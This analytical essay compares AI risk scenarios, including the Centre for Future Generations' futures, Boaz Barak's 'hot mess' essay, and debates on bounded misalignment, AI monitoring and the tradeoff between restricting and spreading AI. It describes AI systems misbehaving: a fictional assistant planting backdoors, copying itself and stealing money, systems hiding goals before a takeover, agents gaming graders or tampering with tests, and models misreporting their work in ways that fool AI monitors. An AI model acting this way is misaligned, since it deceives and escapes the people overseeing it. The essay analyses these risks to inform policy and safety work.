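CFG began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether anyone knows a method that reliably gives AI systems their developers' goals, even when the systems are too capable for humans to judge their work. Others concern safeguards against misuse, powerful models that anyone can download, and a binding international agreement.

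Nine such questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten story outlines. The UK Government Office for Science built its scenarios in a similar way, but it leaves out policy interventions so that officials can test their own against the scenarios. CFG includes treaties, bans and licenses in its stories, so the harm that misaligned AI does in them depends partly on how CFG imagines governments will react.

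Two of the team's choices affect how often each danger appears. CFG reasoned that AI is less likely to become highly capable and autonomous if it cannot automate AI research, which makes misalignment less dangerous, so it dropped the combinations in which AI can neither be aligned nor automate AI research. CFG had therefore largely ruled out a catastrophe from misaligned AI in the slower scenarios before writing them. It also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, because it thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policy, not because it considered the omitted futures unlikely.

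Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. They included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Tom Davidson of Forethought. So any resemblance between CFG's stories and *AI 2027* is weak evidence that the two groups reached the same view independently.

CFG places the finished scenarios approximately on two axes to help readers compare them. One runs from gradual to fast progress, and the other from development spread across many competitors to development under a single dominant actor. CFG assumes that the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest. The scenarios differ more sharply in how far AI can take over the research that improves it.

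### The five scenarios

In *Plateau*, developers run short of good training data, and larger models bring only small improvements. AI agents often learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Investors lose interest, and companies turn to smaller models that run on phones and laptops. In 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one last enormous training run.

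In *Big AI*, agents become very useful but still need human supervision. Few companies can afford to build them. By mid-2027, three American firms control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI, and their customers have fewer and fewer alternatives.

In *Diplomacy*, an AI assistant called Nova secretly installs back doors in FrontierAI's systems while helping the company's engineers improve security. After Nova is released, a user tells it to make quick money from cryptocurrency. It finds one of the back doors, copies itself to rented servers and takes about $140,000, mainly through online scams. FrontierAI and the US military shut the copies down, but the incident frightens governments into cooperating. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, though both continue to develop them.

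In *Arms Race*, the United States and China draw their leading AI companies into secret military projects. China steals American models, and each country attacks the power supply of the other's data centers. In July 2028 China proposes a pause in military AI development. The United States refuses because it could not check whether China was complying.

In *Take-off*, AI automates AI research, and by 2028 tens of thousands of agents work together using a code that humans cannot read. Companies release superintelligent systems, some of which anyone can download. Terrorists use one to create a virus, and a few people die before a lockdown stops the outbreak. By 2030 AI runs entire organizations, and the humans nominally in charge mostly approve its recommendations.

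### What decides each ending

The table sorts the endings in the full document by the main cause of the outcome. The classification is not CFG's own.

| Scenario | Ending | What happens | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter | FrontierAI's last big model disappoints and AI shares crash, but people have time to adapt to useful, limited AI | Nothing catastrophic |
| Plateau | Decentralised Mayhem | A research collective breaks the safeguards of a downloadable model, and hackers use the uncensored versions that spread online to attack companies and local governments | Misuse |
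| Big AI | The Agent Economy | AI does about 40% of America's cognitive work by 2029, while unemployment and inequality rise | Economic or social breakdown, in a mild form |
| Big AI | Silicon Blackmail | Three companies threaten to withdraw their services, and governments learn not to provoke them | Human concentration of power |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia | Researchers find a way to detect and correct deceptive AI, and a treaty limits advanced development to licensed companies | Nothing catastrophic |
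| Diplomacy | Unstable Pause | Alignment research falls behind, and the United States and China loosen their agreement | Conflict between states |
| Arms Race | Hot War | China invades Taiwan, and largely automated forces escalate the fighting | Conflict between states |
| Arms Race | Multipolar World | A blockade of Taiwan leads to a nuclear standoff, then to a truce that nobody can fully verify | Conflict between states |
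| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution | AI runs a booming economy, and humanity slows down to decide what future it wants | Nothing catastrophic |
| Take-off | Loss of Control | AI systems that only seemed aligned take over the world | Misaligned AI |

Conflict between states decides three endings, and three others contain no catastrophe. Misaligned AI, misuse, concentration of power and economic breakdown decide one each.

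Loss of Control is the clearest case. In early 2032, bird-sized drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours. Their successors all want to build robots as fast as possible. People gradually realize that most advanced AI systems hid their goals until they controlled enough of the economy, the armed forces and the internet. The systems' goals conflict, so they negotiate and build a joint successor, much as the American and Chinese AIs do in the *Race* ending of *AI 2027*. But here a few of them care about humans and secure protected zones that together are the size of North America. People live there in comfort but cannot leave, and by 2196 only 220 million remain.

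### The doubtful cases

The Cognitive Revolution is the hardest ending to classify. Özcan and colleagues write that AI systems "still act in line with human welfare" in 2031, but by 2032 some have developed a drive to solve mathematical problems and occasionally use resources that people need. Others have gone rogue and are trying to get more computing power. These systems are misaligned, but the world also resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, since many people withdraw from politics and feel they have lost control.

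The last passage makes "nothing catastrophic" the better fit for this ending. Progress slows because humanity chooses to reflect before committing to a particular future, which suggests that people can still change course. If the AI systems arranged this choice or could overrule it, the ending would belong in another category.

In Unstable Pause, the most advanced AI systems stop reasoning in readable text, and outside researchers cannot test them because the agreement forbids their release. A misaligned system could therefore go unnoticed, but no system causes a disaster before the story stops in mid-2031. The decisive event comes when the American president lets FrontierAI run a limited number of its new research agents, partly to stay ahead of China. China does the same within days, and the story's final sentence blames competition between great powers.

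Licensed Utopia has a good ending largely because of misaligned AI. Nova's theft does limited damage, and governments respond by funding the research that later makes AI safe. If Nova had behaved well, they might not have acted in time. This complicates the counterfactual share, because removing a minor case of misalignment could make a major one more likely. The ending also has some concentration of power, since only a few companies obtain licenses. But governments inspect those companies, tax them at 25% and can stop issuing licenses, so the companies do not decide the outcome.

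The table lists Decentralised Mayhem under misuse because people deliberately cause the harm and society does not collapse. The scenario could also count as social breakdown, because the attacks destroy much of the public's trust in digital services and news, but better defenses lead to an uneasy stability by 2029.

The classification of The Agent Economy depends on the version. In the full document, unemployment rises steadily and displaced workers struggle to find secure jobs. In the milder web version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a European company builds competitive models, many small businesses and freelancers flourish, and governments begin to test job guarantees, so that version belongs under "nothing catastrophic". Silicon Blackmail also differs online, where the European Commission refuses to give in and American companies begin suspending their services.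 It still belongs under concentration of power, because Europe has no good replacement for those services. The Centre says in its July 2026 grant report, *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, that it has revised the published scenarios, which may explain the differences.

### What the count shows

The table shows which causes CFG wanted policymakers to prepare for. CFG chose the endings for variety, as the UK government did with its five futures, so one ending in ten does not mean a 10% chance. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each future seriously.

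The number of endings decided by a given cause is a poor guide to how likely that cause is, as the history of *Arms Race* shows. CFG first assumed that the race would lead to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the two powers might instead settle into a long standoff, so the team added *Multipolar World*. That raised the number of endings decided by conflict between states from two to three, although nobody had learned that such conflict was more likely.

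The endings also stop at different times. *Hot War* stops in 2028, when the United States may be only months from superhuman AI. Neither government has a plan for controlling it, and commanders are leaving more and more decisions to AI, so it would soon matter greatly whether those systems were aligned. In *Take-off*, the misaligned systems wait until 2032 to reveal themselves. An ending that stops in 2028 or 2029 leaves no time for misalignment to emerge that late, so the count probably understates the danger from misaligned AI in futures where AI keeps improving.

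The weight of misaligned AI also depends on how severe each ending is. Loss of Control is the only ending in which humans clearly lose power for good. Hot War could lead to a nuclear exchange, but the story stops before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. In Silicon Blackmail, people still hold elections and could in principle break up the companies. Someone concerned mainly with irreversible harm would therefore give misaligned AI far more weight than its share of one ending in ten. An official planning for the next three years might reasonably care more about cyberattacks, unemployment and dependence on foreign companies.

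The ten endings are also no longer equally plausible. *Plateau* assumes that AI progress has largely flattened by late 2026, with agents that lose track during long tasks, but the length of software tasks that leading models can complete rose steeply. Without *Plateau*, eight endings remain. In six of them, AI speeds up its own development, which is the condition under which CFG considers misalignment a serious danger.

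### Safeguards and centralized power

The Centre for Future Generations lists weak technical safeguards and centralized power among its five main conclusions, which it does not rank. It argues that safety methods based on human feedback and supervision may fail as AI becomes more capable and autonomous. It cites tests by METR in which OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the timing of its own programs so that they appeared to run faster. It also says that there is still no systematic science of safe AI, and that commercial and international competition encourages developers to treat the symptoms of a fault instead of its cause.

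CFG is pessimistic about treaties as well. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show whether its computers are training a harmless chatbot or a military system. Meaningful cooperation may therefore come only after a serious incident. *Diplomacy* may understate the harm such an incident would do, because Nova reveals the danger by stealing only a small sum. A system that hid its goals more carefully might give no such warning.

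CFG warns that whoever controls the leading models, chips and data centers could gain great influence over governments. Large technology companies have already threatened to withdraw services from entire regions, and CFG considers the European Union especially vulnerable because it controls little of what advanced AI requires. CFG also shares Forethought's worry about coups carried out with AI, but none of the ten endings contains one, so the endings don't cover everything CFG worries about.

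In April 2026 the Centre for Future Generations used its five scenarios to choose policies for Europe. For *AI Preparedness*, evaluators rated more than 40 proposals and kept 20 that seemed likely to work well in all five. They marked six as most urgent. One of these, funding basic research on AI safety, directly concerns misaligned AI. Another would make models harder to misuse, and a third would strengthen defenses against cyberattacks. The other three would make it easier to raise capital, hire AI experts into government and build data centers.

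For this list, the evaluators looked for policies that help in every future and gave lower priority to those that suit only one. A measure that only prevented Loss of Control would score badly in four of the five scenarios, even if it saved humanity in the fifth. The list is therefore not evidence that CFG considers misaligned AI a minor problem.

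## Boaz Barak's families of failure: many causes at once

Most of the Centre for Future Generations' endings have one main cause. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, guesses that a real disaster would have many causes at once. He published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on his blog, Windows on Theory, in July 2026, speaking for himself, not his employers. He assumes that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly, for the United States or for humanity, and asks what could have caused this. He says the year could as well be 2035 or 2040.

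Barak considers a good outcome more likely than not. His guesses about causes are about how to divide the probability of a bad outcome, however small, among them. He looks at several causes partly because a measure against one, such as restricting access to the best models, can make another worse.

### The five families

*Catastrophic misuse* covers cyberattacks and attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. When code takes little effort to write, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing security flaws, and a small hospital could have AI agents watch its network around the clock. He is less sure about biological weapons, because many attackers may be able to get the materials and equipment and lack only the knowledge. In his view, models that refuse to help mainly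 give people time to build other defenses, such as early detection of new viruses.

Barak compares two stories of *misalignment and loss of control*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI called Sable escapes and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. Barak finds the other story, *AI 2027*, much more realistic because it depends less on a sudden jump in ability. He cannot rule out that scenario, but he thinks experience with recent models makes it less likely, and he expects warning signs if the world is heading that way.

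*Concentration of power* could come from extreme inequality or from a government that uses AI to end democracy. Barak thinks that as long as people could vote, they would not put up with the inequality. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* objected that governments often ignore what most people want, and that a company with very capable AI could lobby each member of Congress individually. Barak answered that this is much harder when people feel the effects in their daily lives.

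He takes the threat from governments more seriously. AI tax officials ordered to go after a president's opponents would not resign or talk to the press. To prevent this, Barak would rather give strong AI to the people who watch the government, including legislators, judges and journalists, than rely on the AI's good character. He thinks an AI inside a classified system sees too little of the world to recognize a power grab.

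In a *geopolitical shift*, AI lets authoritarian countries gain power over democracies. Barak is thinking mainly of China. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its public is far more positive about AI.

The last family, the *hot mess*, covers disasters with no single identifiable cause. Several of the other dangers might occur in milder forms and together cause a disaster that none of them would have caused alone. Barak guesses that if things go badly, it will be in this way. The families can overlap, so his guess doesn't divide the risk into five shares that add up to 100%.

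### From job losses to a first strike

Windows on Theory gives a rough example of a hot mess. Many people lose their jobs and blame AI, fairly or not. Public opinion turns against AI, which slows data center construction, and computing power runs short. Companies reserve what they have for their most profitable customers, so the gap widens between those who can use a lot of AI and those who cannot.

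Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage. The US government panics, bars all new models from general release, and wants more of the computing power for itself. After that, only the AI companies' own researchers and the national security agencies use the best models. Rumors spread about what these systems can do, fueled by one or two incidents in which internal models act in the outside world without permission because they are misaligned.

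China turns away from open models and starts a secret program of its own. Each side fears the other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they raced to build the hydrogen bomb. Eventually one side believes that its AI and robots have given it a large but temporary advantage, and it gives in to the temptation to strike first.

Misaligned AI enters this story only once, in the incidents that feed the rumors. The story would probably work without it. A leak or an official's boast could also start rumors, and China would have reason to worry about a secret American program even if every model in it behaved perfectly. Preventing the terrorist attack, or responding to it with less secrecy, would do more to stop this sequence of events than preventing the misalignment.

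Misalignment could also matter at the last step, although Barak does not put it there. Leaders would learn about their advantage partly from their own AI systems. If those systems exaggerated how well their work was going, a government might start a war in the false belief that it had a lead. A fault like the sycophancy of today's chatbots, in a system that generals relied on, would be enough to cause this without any hidden plan.

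Barak lists other lesser failures that could combine in a different order. Two of them could happen without a misaligned system. Politics might swing between rushing AI into use and banning it, and produce the worst of both, with autonomous weapons going ahead while self-driving cars and medical uses are held up. Countries with nuclear weapons might fear that AI will soon make good defenses against them possible, and use their weapons while they still work.

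### Bounded misalignment

Barak gives less weight to scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues a long-term goal of its own, because current models fail in a different way. They can be dishonest, lazy or disobedient, and they sometimes cheat, but their failures are related to the task they were given. Told to make a program pass its tests, a model might write code that works only for those tests, or delete files it should have left alone in trying to succeed. It does not pretend to fix the program while working on an unrelated plan. Barak calls this "bounded misalignment".

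Barak points to an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages, so the model could clearly make and carry out a long plan. This is evidence against the view that current models are too weak to scheme.

If misalignment is bounded, AI systems can monitor one another. Barak explained this on LessWrong with the example of twin brothers taking the same course. A professor would be foolish to let one supervise the other's exam, yet AI companies regularly have one copy of a model monitor another. He argued that this works because each copy does the job in its own instructions. If all copies shared a secret goal, a hundred monitors could agree on the same false report. But if monitors only make honest mistakes, adding more of them helps. If five monitors each missed a fifth of all violations, independently of one another, all five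 would miss the same violation only about once in 3,000 cases.

Real monitors are less independent than that. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described how models often oversell their work, skip the difficult parts and, on very hard tasks, cheat without making it clear. The post attributes this to habits learned in training rather than coherent hidden goals, which fits Barak's idea. But AI reviewers often believed the misleading reports, occasionally even after being told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place. If one report fools all five monitors, the last four add nothing, even if the monitors aren't colluding.

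A more basic objection, from a commenter on LessWrong, is that a failure can be closely related to the task and still be a plot against the user. An AI told to maximize profits might take power from its owners because power helps it make profits. The commenter thinks an AI will work against people when its goals differ even slightly from theirs, it has an opportunity to gain by doing so, and no trained rule such as honesty stops it. Today's models rarely get such an opportunity, but AI that runs whole organizations for months would get many.

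Barak replied that he cares about the kind of misalignment that would stop models from monitoring one another. This is a reasonable answer to the profit example, because a second copy told to report misconduct would have no stake in the profits and so no reason to keep quiet. But it works only if the monitor understands what it sees and the owners are willing to act on a warning about a system that is making them rich.

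### Incoherent AI, a different kind of hot mess

AI researchers also use "hot mess" for something else, a model whose mistakes do not add up to any consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how often models fail in this way. They generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when all the errors are consistent, to 1, when they are all random.

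The longer the models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

This gives some support to Barak's doubts about scheming, since Agent-4 has to stick to its plan for months. But the experiments used models from 2025, and a model that deliberately hid its goals could have done well on all of them. Incoherence also measures only the share of errors that are random, so a very capable model could make few errors, most of them random, and still occasionally pursue a dangerous goal. If the prediction is right, misaligned AI would more often add to Barak's kind of hot mess, by causing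 accidents that frighten people, than cause a takeover.

### Will misalignment grow or shrink?

Barak does not define bounded misalignment precisely, try to prove that it is the main kind in current models, or claim that it will last. He says it could end if models began to show the same long-term goal whatever job they were doing, or if companies replaced their many separate copies with a single system that talks to everyone and has access to everything. He thinks building such a system would be a bad idea.

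He also concedes that scheming is hard to test for and will get harder as models become better at recognizing their situation. He therefore wants developers to monitor models throughout training, for a chance to catch a schemer before it is good at hiding.

Even bounded misalignment could do enormous harm if people rely on AI for important enough work. Barak's main example is AI that helps build its successors. He pictures this as a continuous process and expects misalignment to grow or shrink along the way, since it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed exactly the same. If each generation of AI had 10% fewer faults than the one before, about an eighth would remain after 20 generations, while 10% more each time would lead to nearly seven times as many. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink through investment and careful work, without new discoveries, but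 he says this remains to be seen.

It could also level off without any coincidence, if companies fixed faults only until customers stopped complaining and then turned to other things. Redwood Research expects easily noticed faults to improve fairly quickly, but is somewhat skeptical that commercial pressure alone will fix the ones that are hard to measure. Those include faults in alignment research, so bounded misalignment could persist in the work meant to remove it.

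### How much of the guess comes from the category

The hot mess may be the most probable family because it is the broadest. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the AI 2027 scenario unrealistically smooth, because the real world would produce a few shocks, such as a terrorist attack or a war over Taiwan. The hot mess covers all such shocks, while a single scenario can include only a few.

Barak's example is therefore much less likely than the family it belongs to, as Lifland said of concrete stories in general. If the example had eight steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of only about 6%, even if it were certain to start. The family could still be likely, but the example adds little evidence that it is.

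This family can also grow at the expense of the others. Barak would presumably put the *Race* ending of *AI 2027* under misalignment, but another forecaster could call it a hot mess because the race with China helped cause it. The family's share depends heavily on how strictly forecasters apply "no single cause".

For the same reason, the guess is hard to prove wrong. It has no probability and no firm date. When a commenter complained that this made the guess impossible to check, Barak replied that he was "not a super forecaster nor pretending to be one". That is reasonable for an informal essay, but readers have only one well-informed person's judgment, which they cannot compare with a record of earlier forecasts.

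Kasirzadeh has answered a similar complaint, that her accumulative catastrophes are too complex to predict. She argues that the complexity is a reason to monitor how different harms affect one another and to look for early signs that society is becoming fragile. Such monitoring would make the hot mess scenario easier to test. If unemployment rose for years without making politics more volatile, for example, the first steps of Barak's story would look less plausible. But Kasirzadeh leaves open where the danger thresholds lie, so it is not yet clear which measurements should cause alarm.

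### What the First World War supports

Barak compares the hot mess to the First World War. No country intended a four-year global conflict, he writes, but structural factors and one immediate trigger produced it. Levy and Vasquez partly support this account in *The Outbreak of the First World War*. Most observers in 1914 thought governments would manage the crisis, as they had managed earlier ones, but within days it was out of control. The war is good evidence that a catastrophe can have many causes and surprise the people who helped bring it about.

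The example is much weaker evidence that most catastrophes are like this. Barak picked it because it fits, and historians do not agree that it does. For half a century, the leading view held Germany mainly responsible, often on the grounds that its leaders feared Russia's growing power and preferred to fight sooner. Other historians have increasingly challenged this view. Levy and Vasquez quote the historian Paul Kennedy's remark that the war offers enough data to suit any theory. The explanation that blames Germany does resemble the end of Barak's story, in which a country attacks because it expects to lose its advantage, but it also gives the war something close to a main cause.

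Barak leaves open whether removing one cause would have prevented the disaster, and the debate about 1914 is most useful on this question. Some people call the war "over-determined", which strictly means that several separate sets of causes were each enough to bring it about. If so, removing one set would not have prevented the war. Levy and Vasquez object that many of the supposed causes, such as the alliances and the rivalries between states, had existed for years. The crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 did not lead to a general war despite these causes, so something more was needed in 1914.

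The same distinction determines how much misaligned AI matters in a hot mess. If the disaster requires all of its causes, solving alignment would prevent it, so misalignment would have a large counterfactual share even though nobody would name it as the cause. If unemployment, secrecy and international rivalry could lead to war without misalignment, solving alignment would help little. Barak's example is closer to the second case, because other things could have started the rumors.

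He nevertheless puts technical safety and alignment first among the measures that would help in most of his scenarios. Governments can't use AI to oversee officials until they can trust it, and more reliable systems would cause fewer of the incidents that make politics volatile. He also wants stronger defenses against attacks, laws that stop officials from using AI to grab power, and widely shared economic gains, since a hot mess becomes much more likely if most people bear the costs while a few collect the profits.

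## Where each scenario puts the danger, and how the remedies conflict

In Barak's hot mess, trouble builds up in job markets, in public opinion and between two governments. In *AI 2027*, most of what matters happens inside one company. Where the danger arises affects who could notice it in time and what they could do about it. The table compares all six cases. Few of them come with a list of warning signs, so the warning-signs column is based mostly on events in the stories.

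| Case | Who ends up with power | Where the decisive events happen | How fast | Visible warning | Remedy the authors favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Misaligned AI, or a committee of company leaders and officials | Inside one lab and the committee that oversees it | Months | Inconclusive signs of deception, which insiders see and one of them leaks | A verified slowdown by the United States and China (Plan A) |
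| Kastner's chief executive | One man | Inside the same lab, then around the president | Weeks to make the AI loyal, one or two years to rule | Very little, because the AI appears to follow the company's rules | Early transparency, and oversight of company staff that nobody can tamper with |
| Gradual disempowerment | No humans or, in Davidson's view, a few owners and leaders | Across the economy, culture and the state | Years to decades | Wages fund less of the state, and officials approve decisions they do not understand | No complete plan yet |
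| AI as normal technology | The people and organizations that own and use AI | In workplaces, markets and public institutions | Decades | Accidents and job losses as AI spreads | Resilience and wide adoption |
| Five futures from the Centre for Future Generations | Companies, states, AI systems or nobody in particular | Labs in *Take-off*, governments in *Arms Race*, markets in *Big AI* | Three to seven years | From a small theft by an AI to systems that seem aligned until they take over | Policies that work in all five futures |
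| Barak's hot mess | Nobody in particular, or the country that strikes first | Between job markets, voters and rival governments | About a decade | Many moderate problems at once | Better alignment, stronger defenses, limits on government use of AI, shared gains |

### A few labs or many institutions

In scenarios where misaligned AI decides the outcome, the danger usually arises in a few labs over a short period. An intelligence explosion can begin only where someone has both the best models and the computing power to improve them. An AI with hidden goals is also most likely to keep them hidden while few people can examine it. Mass job loss and the slow decline of human influence result instead from the decisions of thousands of companies and officials.

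Unlike the other human dangers, a seizure of power depends on many of the same conditions as a takeover by misaligned AI. The chief executive in Kastner's scenario needs the same lab, the same few months and the same secrecy as Agent-4. Evidence that AI progress will be fast and secret should therefore make a forecaster more worried about both dangers, but it does little to show which is more likely.

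The pattern also has exceptions on the other side. In the Centre's Loss of Control ending, AI systems spread through the economy for years before they act, and the subtle misalignment Davidson imagines has no decisive moment.

Different people see the warning signs in each scenario. Unemployment figures are public, but people can argue for years about what caused them. Signs that a model is deceiving its developers may reach only a few employees, and outsiders can act on them only if the company discloses them or somebody leaks them.

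*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that social measures have more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Whether people misuse AI depends on who has access to it, what they want and who is watching them. Once a sufficiently powerful AI that wants to disempower humanity is loose, laws and institutions cannot hold it back. The argument is convincing for the period after release. But rules about what companies may build, and how fast, take effect earlier and could matter as much for takeover as for misuse.

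### Restricting AI or spreading it

One response to dangerous AI is to restrict it to a few trusted organizations. Fewer people could then use it for attacks, and fewer developers would race one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and tempts programmers to loosen restraints. Officials might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

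It also mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which many actors can each take a dangerous step and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe and releasing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 19% with four developers and about 64% with 20.

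*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments that would be first to get the most advanced chips and to carry out most of the largest training runs. It acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four leading projects to perhaps one, and calls for oversight by Congress and the courts. It compares the partnership with a single project run by one company or one country, which makes the partnership look good. The partnership looks worse when compared with several competing companies, which can check one another's AI for secret loyalties.

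If AI is spread widely, more people can defend themselves and no company can easily exploit its customers' dependence, but criminals get the same tools and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an inescapable tension between controlling a superintelligence, which would require central authority over the technology, and protecting people from one another, which requires preventing such authority. They doubt that policymakers can resolve it by compromise.

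In the web version of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, similar restrictions on open models have different results. In Decentralised Mayhem, governments ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but only after hackers have obtained an uncensored model. Small businesses then have to buy protection from the companies that sell closed models. In Silicon Blackmail, the United States restricts open models of that size early, and Europe is left without a good replacement for American services. The Agent Economy has a similar American restriction, but Europe requires publicly funded models to be open, and customers who dislike the American products can often switch. These outcomes are invented and cannot show what would happen, but they make it plausible that a restriction concentrates power much less when customers can switch to other suppliers.

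Restrictions may also fail. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that limits on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, so a single discovery that made models cheaper to train could defeat the policy. They also note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear of helping criminals. Courts and later officials lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The precedent is weaker for a model that could help someone design a virus, since encryption mainly protects its users. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Americans accepted broader government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

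Barak wants restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, combined with close monitoring of how people use the models. On Windows on Theory, he imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who is considering using an American model for an illegal operation. The officer loses nothing by trying if the model can only refuse, but trying becomes much less attractive if it might expose the whole plan. For this to work, companies would have to keep some records of private conversations, so Barak suggests that only AI monitors should read them, under strict rules about what they may report. The idea does not help with downloaded models, which people can run without a company monitoring them.

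He also questions whether keeping the best models inside labs and security agencies is the cautious choice. Those organizations would use them for their most sensitive work, including training successor models, and failures could go unnoticed because so few people would be looking. This is a strong objection to secrecy if the concern is misaligned AI, but a weaker argument for public release, because a public model also has to resist misuse by any criminal who tries it.

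Plan A avoids part of the conflict by limiting how fast everyone may advance while letting more companies and countries catch up. Barak was pleasantly surprised by how much it would distribute power. He still worries that a pause could protect the companies already ahead, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favored countries that had already tested weapons. Very intrusive inspections could also concentrate power.

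### What a claim of catastrophe has to explain

Some of this disagreement comes from treating concentrated power as if it were already a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of how safeguards could fail, argues that anyone who claims concentrated power leads to catastrophe has to explain how it becomes harmful and why the available means of correcting it fail. Spreading AI is not automatically safe either, because governments may be unable to monitor capabilities that many people have.

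By this standard, Silicon Blackmail does not fully describe a permanent disaster, because voters and regulators could still act against the companies. Kastner's story goes further because the executive gradually replaces the president's advisers with people loyal to him.

The analysis also divides the probability of a permanent loss, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, into two parts:

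P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids a permanent loss if a catastrophe happens. The last term includes gradual disempowerment. The analysis gives no estimates, but invented numbers show how a remedy could backfire. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance, Q is 80% and the last term is 3%, the total is 5%. Restrictions that halved the chance of a catastrophe would reduce the total to 4%. But if they also concentrated power enough to raise the last term to 5%, the total would instead rise to 6%.

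### Aligned AI is also more useful to a dictator

A similar conflict exists inside alignment research. AI that does what its controllers want is less likely to take power for itself, but more useful to a controller who wants power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this dilemma for AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. They count both a terrorist attack and a seizure of power by a company's leaders as "misuse".

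The case for fearing misaligned AI rests on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Critics object that extreme power may be hardly more useful than moderate power, and that trying to get it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for an AI far superior to humans, and that some goals have no natural limit. An AI told to maximize pleasure could always use more resources, unlike one told to have fun tonight. Other critics expect AI to act on a collection of learned habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. Even then, training could favor power-seeking habits because they are useful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the argument credible but say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

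An AI aligned with only one group may harm everyone else. Developers could in principle avoid this by aligning the AI with everyone whose interests matter, but a thief or a government that obtained the model could retrain it to serve other goals.

The danger also depends on whether the AI updates its goals when its controllers change their minds. If it kept the goals it first adopted from them, it would be a poor tool for a long plot, but it would become misaligned as their wishes changed. Always following their current wishes would avoid that misalignment but make the AI much more useful to a plotter.

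Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that this is a tradeoff, and that its size depends on the alignment method. They think some influential methods probably make catastrophic misuse more likely:

- *Learning from feedback* trains a model on ratings of its answers by people or by another AI. It makes the model more helpful and honest, and so a better source of dangerous information for a user who gets around its refusals. A small amount of further training can remove the refusals cheaply.
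- *Representation engineering* changes the activity inside a model, for example to make it more honest. The same technique can make it less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, which developers have, as does anyone with a downloaded or stolen copy.
- *Corrigibility* means that a system lets people correct it. Whoever gains control of such a system can also give it a new purpose.

Research on robustness is a good candidate for easing the tradeoff. It aims to keep a model's behavior stable in unfamiliar situations and when users try to trick it, and it does not give anyone finer control over the model's goals. Control methods, which aim to keep AI safe even if it works against its developers, also look promising. Alignment may still be worth pursuing even if it makes misuse more likely.

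Robustness helps most against outside users. It would do little to stop Kastner's executive, who can have the model retrained, and it could make a secret loyalty harder to remove. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge the general problem that people cannot easily redirect a perfectly robust system if its first goals were bad, so they also call good governance essential.

The tradeoff is one reason why the counterfactual share of misaligned AI may be smaller than its probability share.

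### Measures that help in most cases

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the beliefs behind them turn out to be wrong. Requiring companies to reveal what they train AI to do fits this well, and people who disagree about the main danger support it. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both camps say that the public should know which guidelines and constraints companies try to build into their models. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compares such openness to the ingredient label on food. Kastner, writing for the AI Futures Project, wants transparency to start early. He also suggests that powerful AI used inside a company should have to follow its written rules, so that no executive has an unrestricted version to help with a plot. For Barak, one response to concentrated power is more openness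 about how labs and governments use AI.

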